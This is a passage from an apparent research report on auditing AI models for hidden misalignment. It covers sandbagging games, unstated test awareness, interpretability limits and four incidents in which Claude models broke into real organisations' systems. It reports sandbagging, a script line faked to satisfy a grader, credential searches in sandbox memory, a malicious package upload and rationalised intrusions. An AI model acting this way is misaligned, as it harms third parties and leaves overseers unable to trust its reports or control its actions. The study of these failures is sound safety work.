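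The yes-or-no models come from *Pando* (2026), which tests what interpretability adds once the auditor has fully used the model's own explanations. An agent sees ten questions and answers from a model, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and has to predict the model's other decisions. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. An auditor can't count on a scheming model to explain itself truthfully, so this result doesn't show how much interpretability helps in the case where it matters most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also raises the possibility that gains measured on implanted quirks may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

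### Games with an active opponent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a more adversarial test of auditors, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to identify which were sandbagging, meaning deliberately scoring below their ability on capability tests. A model that sandbags could hide a dangerous skill from its developer.

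In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort. With 40 person-hours, the blue team used behavioural methods to catch one of the two sandbagging models. It became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms about the three models that were not sandbagging.

For the final game, the red team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating a real, weaker model unless a hidden signal was present. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the three models that did not sandbag had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The blue team had the models' weights and could read their activations, change their inputs and compare them with a weak model known not to sandbag. It could not train the models in the first phase.

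After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It correctly flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three sound models and wrongly concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the sound models, Yew, was the known-sound reference model with layers added that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. They gave a 95% probability that Yew was sandbagging, though the scoring rules encouraged confident answers.

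Behavioural methods caused most of these errors. The team had tried many prompts, expecting that if one happened to unlock a sandbagger's abilities, the sandbagger would improve more than sound models. But Cedar improved less than some sound models, and even apparently irrelevant prompts raised sound models' scores.

Interpretability came closer to the truth. Linear probes trained to separate honest from dishonest characters gave Cedar strongly raised scores on many tasks, more consistently than for any other model. But the double negatives also set off the probes. One sound model's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The team's own checks showed that the probes did not work at all on Oak. The auditors were unsure what the probes were detecting, so they gave little weight to the scores, even though these were their best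 evidence against Cedar.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model on one correctly worked example from a test and measured how much the model's score rose. This evidence is still behavioural because it consists of test scores, although the team needed the weights to obtain it. Cedar improved sharply, and the team caught it. The team also dropped its accusation against one sound model, but it lost a correct answer by lowering its suspicion of Oak below 50%. The final score was two out of five.

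The auditors ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed the model. False alarms would still have been a problem, because the same treatment raised one sound model's score on science questions by 10 points. After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features, but they could not say whether blind auditors would have distinguished these from harmless ones.

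The red team had trained the sandbagging models directly to deceive evaluators, as a malicious developer might, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident. The models could sandbag without reasoning about it in writing, so the auditors had no written reasoning that would reveal it.

### False alarms

Auditors who expect to find a hidden quirk in a model often report one even when nobody has added one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests an AI auditor that reads only a model's answers and either describes a quirk or concludes that there is none. The test includes an ordinary Llama 70B model with no added quirk. The auditor wrongly reported a quirk in 92% of trials when the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, and in 51% and 47% of trials with two other prompts.

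Even with a false-alarm rate of 47%, a flag would raise the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 16% in the running example, where sensitivity is 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability would rise to 64%. The auditor usually reported a vague aim of maximising user engagement, which could plausibly describe most models. Ignoring such vague findings might lower the false-alarm rate, but it would also let through a misaligned model if the audit had found only vague signs of its aims.

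### What small samples establish

Most of these exercises test so few models that luck could explain much of the result. An audit that catches only 29% of misaligned models would still catch three out of three about 2.5% of the time (0.29³ ≈ 0.025). The usual 95% confidence interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, so catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%. Catching seven out of ten is compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

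The table shows the same calculation for the other exercises. For the hidden-objective exercise, the interval describes how often comparable teams would succeed with that one model.

| Exercise | Evidence | Caught | 95% interval | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | Mixed | 3 of 4 teams | 19% to 99% | None tested |
| Prompted quirks | Behavioural | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | Not reported |
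| Emergent misalignment | Behavioural | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% | 4 of 4 showed concerning behaviour |
| Saboteurs, human with agent | Behavioural | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 0 of 2 |
| Saboteurs, agent alone | Behavioural | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% | Not reported |
| Evasive model, April 2026 | Not separated | 0 of 1 | 0% to 98% | None reported |
| Sandbagging, without training | Behavioural, some probes | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 3 of 3 |
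| Sandbagging, with training | Mostly behavioural | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% | 2 of 3 |

Suppose a new model passes an audit like the one that caught the three saboteurs. With a 10% prior probability of misalignment and a 5% false-alarm rate, passing lowers that probability to 7.7% if the audit's sensitivity is 29%, and to almost zero if its sensitivity is near 100%. The developer can't tell from the game's result which sensitivity is closer to the truth. The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain, because clearing two out of two sound models is compatible with a rate as high as 84%. At that rate, a flag would raise the probability of misalignment from 10% to at most 12%.

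Audits caught 14 of the 18 test models in Anthropic's exercises on prompted quirks, emergent misalignment, saboteurs and an evasive model, with an interval of 52% to 94% for the catch rate. Combining the exercises this way treats a model following a system prompt and a model trained to evade audits as equally hard to catch. It also mixes work by an unaided agent with work by an agent and an expert. A different set of test models would give a different total, and nobody knows which set would resemble the misaligned models a developer might produce.

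*AuditBench* has far more data, with 896 runs for each set-up. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours in one base model, and they are probably not independent, because an agent that finds flattery once will probably find it again. If they were all independent, the 35.5% success rate for chat alone would be accurate to within about three percentage points. At the other extreme, where all runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail together, the evidence is equivalent to about 5 successes in 14, and the interval runs from 13% to 65%. The comparison between tools is more reliable than the absolute rates, because every tool was tested on the same models. *AuditBench* is therefore better evidence that scaffolded behavioural tools have an advantage on models like these than it is for any particular value of s.

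## Why might a misaligned model pass an audit that works in tests?

Researchers measure an audit's sensitivity on model organisms, but the result applies to a new model only if its misalignment resembles the kind they planted and it behaves much the same under audit as in deployment. A developer can also reduce an audit's sensitivity by training models to pass it, and interpretability tools may not cover the part of the computation that causes the misalignment.

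### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can leave traces that are surprisingly easy to read. They ran 33 organisms, and the same models before fine-tuning, on 10,000 ordinary web texts not chosen for any link to the planted behaviour, then averaged the differences in activations at the first five tokens.

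Those differences often revealed what the model had been trained to do. When the researchers converted them into words, the results for a model that had learned to give risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they used the differences to steer a model that had learned to express a love of cats, it included a "cozy cat coffee" in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

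An AI agent that received this internal evidence and could ask each model five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. Without asking any questions, it identified the aim for 82%. The best agent without the internal evidence did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues treat the result largely as a warning about the model organisms. They suspect that when every example in a narrow training set shares a theme, the model reduces its errors by keeping that theme active all the time, even on unrelated text. A developer's own training covers many subjects, and models that had gone through broad chat training showed few traces or none. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every training example, their agents could no longer reliably name even the general topic of the training. The mixing also weakened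 the planted beliefs in some models, so the agents may have done worse partly because there was less to find.

Treating the agents' success rates as sensitivities, which they are not, shows roughly how much a clean audit's value depends on whether a real misaligned model would carry such traces. With the running example's 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of misalignment after a clean audit is 1.0% if the model would carry them, and 6.7% if it would carry none and the auditor had to rely on questions.

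*The Model Organism Lottery* tests the worry more directly, on 61 small model organisms with harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines. The researchers used seven training methods to instill each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into data that the model's developer had used late in the original training. They also trained 96 more models on the answers of models that had the quirk.

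Both approaches often produced organisms that were harder to read with interpretability tools than the standard kind, and the models trained on another model's answers were generally much harder to read. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. A developer therefore can't measure sensitivity on convenient organisms and subtract a fixed amount for realism.

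Unrealistic organisms can also make interpretability look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues, whose October 2026 work on damaged organisms is discussed above, also planted three biases in a language model's medical reasoning, such as a tendency to give Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor then examined 163 versions of the model. All three interpretability tools helped the auditor find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

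Among the models with the race bias, a tool that turns activations into words revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in the ones that still conversed well (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these are only correlations.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in general chat data unless there is another reason to do it, because it made the organisms' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had little to fix.

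Another approach is to let misalignment develop from flawed training instead of planting it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes one such model, which Anthropic made in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, by training a version of Claude on the worst environments it could find. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated enthusiastically on benchmarks. In behavioural tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

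The method is attractive because nobody chose that pattern in advance. But if auditors removed every sign of grading to make their tests realistic, this model would pass, and it might then misbehave in later training or in internal evaluations, where graders are common.

### Unstated awareness of being tested

A familiar worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that, according to interpretability tools, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing that it did.

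The 29% figure depends heavily on what is counted. It comes from Anthropic's finding of no unstated awareness of being tested in 71.3% of separate conversations. Only 7.6% of the model's individual turns showed awareness, stated or unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. These numbers are consistent, because a conversation with four or five turns has several chances to show awareness at least once. Most full investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

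To get these figures, Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the auditor had mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then ran its activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into sentences, at the token just before each reply. An AI grader checked the output for descriptions such as "a simulated AI safety evaluation". In one conversation, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace and refused to buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described the exchange as a safety evaluation. Refusing was right whether or not the exchange was a test, so awareness of being tested doesn't alone show that the model would have acted differently without it.

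As a control, Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company. The check flagged unstated test awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, and so in at most 1.5% of the transcripts. This suggests that the tool rarely raises false alarms, although Anthropic cautions that it might raise more in real work with higher stakes. More worryingly, the model seems to distinguish tests from real work fairly well.

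The 29% figure is still uncertain. Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, called its measures of awareness imperfect and accepted that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

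If a model recognised 29% of tests, and these were spread evenly over the whole set, it would be only slightly less likely to misbehave during testing. Suppose a misaligned model never misbehaves in conversations it recognises as tests, and misbehaves in 5% of the rest. In 100 test conversations, it has a 99.4% chance of misbehaving at least once if it recognises none of them, and a 97.4% chance if it recognises 29.

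But suppose only ten of the 100 conversations give the model a reason to misbehave, and it has a 50% chance of doing so in each of those it believes is real. The chance that it misbehaves at least once is then 99.9% if it believes all ten are real, 50% if it believes one is, and zero if it believes none are. The overall rate of test awareness could be 29% in all three cases.

Anthropic's data somewhat support the second picture. Unstated awareness of being tested was especially common in scenarios where the model faced shutdown and could try to preserve itself, had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or discovered something unethical or dangerous during a routine task. A scheming model would have the most reason to act in these scenarios. The model's alignment scores in them were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere, but nobody can tell from that comparison what it would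 have done if it had believed the scenarios were real.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also weaken the evidence from its internals. If the model concludes early in a conversation that it is in a test and never works out a harmful plan, its activations may contain no trace of one. An interpretability tool would then find nothing more incriminating than evaluation awareness, which many aligned models also have.

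### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic used steering to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Its researchers used matched pairs of prompts, such as one in which an agent realises that it is in a test and one in which it doesn't, to make vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. They then suppressed each vector in an early version of Mythos Preview during the automated behavioural audit, steering about as strongly as they could without garbling the output.

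Under steering, the early version's stated awareness fell and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. It helped users with harmful requests more often, and there were smaller increases in obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The early version still misbehaved less with steering than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

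If the model had been hiding aims of its own, we would expect power-seeking and deception to rise most. How much their absence should reassure us depends on how often this steering would expose a scheming model. If it would do so half the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 5.5%. If it would do so one time in ten, the probability falls only to 9.5%. We can't tell from the experiment which case applies, because it had no positive control, such as a model known to behave well only when it recognises a test. It did use random vectors as a negative control, which showed that steering in itself did not cause the main effects.

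The increase in harmful assistance is also ambiguous. The model may have been behaving better because it was being tested, or the vector may also represent some general wariness about odd requests, in which case removing it would make the model easier to exploit even outside a test.

There is some evidence that "evaluation awareness" is too broad a target. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the written reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B by what the model thought was being tested. In every steering condition, the model complied more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits, by 24 to 46 percentage points. A steering vector that suppresses both beliefs could therefore push behaviour in either direction, depending on which belief had been more common.

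Reading a model's output can't replace examining its internals, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models in simulated workplace scenarios and found that most of them almost never said they were being tested. It also found that implausible tasks triggered awareness more than unrealistic settings did, which suggests that making the settings more elaborate may be the wrong way to improve tests.

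### Tests compared with real use

The simplest check on evaluation awareness is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) made this comparison for six OpenAI models in November. The test measures whether an AI agent respects warnings it encounters during a long task. The real-use cases were similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All the evidence is behavioural, and Hsu and Arnesen judged awareness by what the models wrote in their reasoning.

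All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their outputs mentioned being under evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases, so the models could distinguish tests from real use, but this did not make them behave better in the test.

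Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that the models often guessed wrong about the purpose of the test. Runs in which the model worked out that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. In some other runs, the model thought the test was about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Those runs succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because the model mistook the warning for the attack and deliberately ignored it.

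A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the right purpose and telling it the wrong one shifted the rate substantially in opposite directions.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a more expected result from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Removing models' awareness of being evaluated led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. The two results are compatible if models try to give evaluators what they seem to want, since the desired answer may be easier to guess in a test for covert harm.

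If an ordinary model guesses a test's purpose badly, the test can make it look worse than it is, which adds false alarms. That could change as models get better at guessing. If every run had inferred the right purpose and the association held, the overall success rate would have risen from 46.1% to 61.3%, with no change in how the models treat warnings in real use. A developer could easily mistake such a rise for progress in alignment. A scheming model would also have a motive to guess well, though there is no sign that any of these six models was scheming.

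The comparison matches tests to real cases only approximately, and its sample is small, with six models from one company. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test remains useful for ranking models even where its absolute figures are misleading.

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, reports that models identified the setting as a test about as rarely in its simulated deployments as in production, and much less often than in traditional tests. In 8 of 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did. Anthropic now also seeds test scenarios with real internal transcripts, according to Business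 Standard.

This method still has trouble with agents, because the simulation has to invent the responses of the software they use, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI expects to have to keep improving its simulations, because new models may easily recognize simulations that fooled the previous generation.

A model that believes a test is real may still behave differently in deployment because deployment differs from the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes this mismatch from evaluation awareness. The evasive model that Anthropic's audit missed in April fits this description. The audit never reproduced the conditions that brought out the model's harmful behaviour, so suppressing evaluation awareness would not have helped.

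### Training a model to pass

An audit also loses value if developers use its results to train the model. Training then rewards any change that stops the audit from flagging the model, whether that change removes the misalignment or only hides it.

In the running example, where p is 10% and s is 80%, suppose the developer trains on the audit's verdict until every model passes. Let g be the share of flagged misaligned models that this really cures, while the others stay misaligned and merely stop setting off the alarm. Assume that no sound model becomes misaligned along the way. The probability that a model is misaligned, now that all of them pass, is

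p × (1 − s × g)

The probability is 2.8% if training cures 90% of them, 6% if it cures half, and the original 10% if it cures none, in which case the clean result provides no evidence of alignment. A developer that kept using the error rates measured before the training would report 2.3% every time, which would be too low unless training cured more than 96% of them.

Nobody knows g for a real system. The available evidence is indirect and concerns what models learn about graders in general. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as capabilities training went on, though nobody had set out to teach them to do so. This happened in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

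Anthropic found something similar when it used interpretability tools during the training of Mythos Preview. The model used macros in a task that forbade them. It then defined a variable at the top of its script that only declared that the script used no macros, apparently to satisfy an automated check. The model's activations suggested that it was reasoning about a grader that it never mentioned in writing. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

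The usual reply is to keep some interpretability methods out of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so they can check a model on new problems. He concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train on what interpretability tools report. He added that even using the tests too often to guide changes in training gradually makes them less independent of training.

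OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. This is sensible, because the alternative is to let a bad run finish. But each modification that follows an alarm favours models that don't raise it, even if the alarm is never part of the reward. Developers also make mistakes, such as the technical error that exposed some of Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward signal.

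A held-out tool, meaning one that played no part in the training, would recover part of the loss. If half of the flagged models in the example were really cured, and the held-out tool caught half of the remaining misaligned models with a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the probability of misalignment from 6% to about 3%. This would work only as long as the developer didn't use the tool's results in the next round of training.

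### How much of the model the tools can see

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stated the remaining doubt most directly in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His argument matters partly because he has spent years building these tools and helped carry out the research on traces of narrow training.

Nanda argues that interpretability can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove its absence. Current tools reproduce a model's activations imperfectly, and the parts they miss could include a deceptive computation. Researchers also lack good ways to measure how much of a model they have understood. It is unclear whether understanding even 99% would be enough, because a large model may rely on many small rules of thumb that each look harmless.

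Suppose a tool correctly explains 90% of a model's computation, and a misaligned plan needs five separate components. If each component has an independent 10% chance of falling in the unexplained part, the tool misses all five once in 100,000 cases. If all five always fall in the same part, it misses them one time in ten. If training has favoured computations that the tool can't read, it may miss them almost every time. An auditor can't tell from the 90% figure which of these situations applies.

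Pervasive misalignment is easier to detect than Nanda's objection suggests. An auditor would only need to find out whether deception is common throughout the model's work, and a partial view could be enough, much as a pollster can survey a sample. The objection is strongest against the claim that a model contains no dangerous reasoning at all, which is the claim a developer would want to make about a very capable system.

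He still sees a use for interpretability. He expects no method, behavioural or internal, to be highly reliable against a system much more capable than its auditors, so he wants to use several imperfect ones. Models' written reasoning is very informative today, but future models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Interpretability is worth having even if it is weaker than behavioural tests, because it can fail for different reasons. It can also improve those tests, for example by steering a model away from recognising that it is being tested. The value of combining the two methods depends on how independent their errors are, and both still rely on the auditors' choice of inputs.

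Amodei's essay, which appeared about ten days earlier, is more hopeful. He imagined something like a brain scan that would have a good chance of revealing whether a new model tends to lie or seek power, as well as flaws nobody had thought to look for. He set a goal for Anthropic to make interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He based his hope partly on an early auditing game in which several teams succeeded. He also worried that highly capable AI might arrive before the scan was ready.

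Auditing games since then somewhat support Nanda's position, because the best behavioural tools beat every interpretability tool in the largest comparison. They don't refute Amodei, who was describing tools that did not yet exist. The verbalizer that detected unstated awareness in Mythos Preview is the kind of tool he had in mind, but it is not yet reliable.

Neither man appears to have reversed his view. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved further in the direction of his essay, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could judge by their usefulness on concrete safety problems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still treated interpretability as central, but alongside better training, monitoring of models in use, and transparency laws. The two now hold fairly similar views on the need for several layers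 of defence, but they still disagree about whether inspecting a model's internals can ever be reliable enough for a clean result to be strong evidence by itself.

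## What have audits of released models found, and what did they miss?

Audits of released models have found reckless behaviour and internal signs that a model recognised the risk in what it was doing. They have not found clear evidence of a hidden goal, and they gave Anthropic no warning that several of its models would break into real organisations' computers. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes much more about its models' internals than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does.

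### Findings from the models' internals

Anthropic first used interpretability in a pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, it misbehaved more often in some tests. The model had often written that it suspected a test, so its outputs had already pointed to the problem. Anthropic added an early form of the activation verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, then combined the verbalizer with features, emotion vectors and steering for Mythos Preview in April.

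The table gives the main findings up to September 2026. The natural language autoencoder in the last two rows is another tool that turns activations into sentences. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

| Model | Tool | What it showed | Did the model's outputs show it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steering | Evaluation awareness held down some misbehaviour | Partly: the model often wrote that it suspected a test |
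| Mythos Preview | Features, verbalizer | The model represented its search for credentials as risky | The search was visible |
| Mythos Preview | Features | Secrecy and evasion, as the model worked around a blocked setting | The workaround was visible, but the text did not mention concealment |
| Mythos Preview | Verbalizer | Unstated awareness of being tested | No |
| Mythos Preview | Readings of activations | Unstated reasoning about a grader | Partly: an odd line in a script |
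| Mythos 5 | Autoencoder, template lens | Possible doubt that the internet was simulated | Partly: the model sometimes admitted doubt when questioned |
| Internal research model | Autoencoder | Possible rationalising | Yes: the model admitted bias when questioned |

In most of these cases, researchers had already seen the behaviour and used the model's internals to interpret it. An auditor who has watched a model search for passwords may learn from its activations why it did so, but doesn't need them to know that something went wrong.

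The feature alarm used during Mythos Preview's training is different because it determined which transcripts people read. In one transcript, the model had to complete a task in a web browser and decided its tools were inadequate. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, gaining much wider control of the machine. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" activated as it did so. Anyone who read the transcript could have seen the problem, but the activations gave Anthropic a reason to read it. The alarm's added value depends on how many such episodes a text-only monitor would have missed.

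### A search for credentials

In one coding session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit, a code change with a digital signature. The model lacked signing credentials and told the user, who replied, "But you did it before!" The model then inspected the program supervising its sandbox, searched the file system for login tokens and read the code that handled credentials. Finally, it tried to pull tokens directly from the supervising program's memory.

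A feature for security risks and data leaks activated at the first inspection and grew stronger during the memory scan. Another, for unsafe code, peaked when the model suggested using low-level tools to dump the memory. The verbalizer's output referred to "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Other features seemed to track the model's effort to finish the job. One for persisting after failure activated after each error, and one that normally responds to words like "jackpot" strengthened as the model made progress. Anthropic interprets these activations as a sign that the model had some awareness that it was crossing a boundary, but finds no clear evidence that it knew its actions were wrong.

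The model may have wanted the credentials for itself. Login tokens would help a model that planned to copy its weights or tamper with other systems, and the signing problem would have given it an excuse to look for them. It may instead have been trying to do what the user asked and carried on despite the risk. Anthropic favours this second explanation but calls it speculation.

The features are weak evidence for either reading, because they would be likely to activate under both. Suppose an auditor gives the hidden goal a probability of 10%, and expects a security-risk feature to activate in 90% of such episodes if the goal exists and in 80% if it doesn't. Seeing the feature activate raises the probability to 11%. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had looked for credentials when no task required them, or had used them for something other than the commit. Anthropic mentions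 neither in its account of the session.

The case of the blocked script is similar. Features for secrecy activated as the model planned a workaround, which was to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the forbidden setting at launch. But the model explained the gap in a comment, so it was probably not trying to hide the workaround. When the safety classifier blocked this version too, the model wrote a script without the workaround.

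The origin of the behaviour also supports the second reading, because it explains the recklessness without assuming a long-term aim. Anthropic found many of these aggressive actions in the base model, before any training as an assistant, and traced some of them to later training data that rewarded them.

A model with a hidden goal would also have to keep it hidden under questioning. Anthropic gave several models a password, told them never to reveal it even in their reasoning, and had an AI investigator try to extract it. None of the models reliably kept the password secret over long conversations. This is only modestly reassuring, since a model may find it easier to avoid a subject nobody has raised than to guard a password an investigator is asking for.

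A model that knowingly misbehaves to complete a task is still misaligned, because Anthropic neither intended nor accepts that behavior. The session therefore makes it almost certain that this version of the model was sometimes misaligned but barely changes the probability of scheming, a difference that a single figure for "misalignment" would hide.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI's published alignment results, including those for GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1, come from behavioural tests and from monitors that read its models' written reasoning.

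Google DeepMind's 2025 safety reports on its Gemini models describe tests for stealth and situational awareness, two abilities that a scheming model would need. These tests are behavioural too, although the company employs Neel Nanda's interpretability team.

Both companies may use interpretability internally without publishing the results. Outsiders can't take undisclosed evidence into account, so they have to judge these companies' models on behaviour alone. This also makes comparisons between companies misleading. Anthropic's models look stranger partly because Anthropic reports features for guilt and secrecy, and a company that publishes no such findings should get no credit for their absence.

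### Four break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. On September 9, Anthropic published a longer alignment assessment and added a fourth incident. All four happened in exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

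Mythos 5 found credentials that let it reach the internet and decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it published the package, 15 outside machines installed it. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

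Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as the fictional one in its exercise. In the most aggressive of four similar runs, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, and the model searched for it and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it identified a real company's name. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed. It tried seven more times during the session, in which it also broke into a third party's machine.

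Anthropic's first search after the incidents did not find them all. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, which Anthropic had brought in to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgement in September and now says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

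The main evidence for the change is behavioural. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI session separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the session, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

Researchers also replayed the session from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real, or hedged, from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It abandoned the original route only when told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those replays.

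Anthropic then compared the model's statements with its activations. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, the template lens found raised scores for words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The autoencoder gave a signal that the environment was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder gives the same signal when the environment really is simulated.

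In 4% of the model's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder's output described rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing out a justification, so the autoencoder may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it did not express.

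The results for the internal research model were similar. It labelled 31% of the evidence it examined as real, while a fresh copy labelled 66% as real. When questioned, it always conceded at least some bias. Asked whether it would proceed if it knew that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoder detected stable signs of rationalising in 10 of those 210 answers (4.8%) and in none where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison used only the other 15 answers, a tool that flagged answers at random at the same 4.8% rate would still have flagged none of them about half the time.

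Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated the attack as one the organisers had arranged. When researchers added a banner forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was limited to reading.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than replays or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. That is understandable, but the July account went wrong by relying on written reasoning, and replays, which use only behaviour, did the most to correct it.

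The finding that Mythos 5 usually stops when told the truth may not hold generally. In a separate UK AI Security Institute test in July, the model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed that session from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

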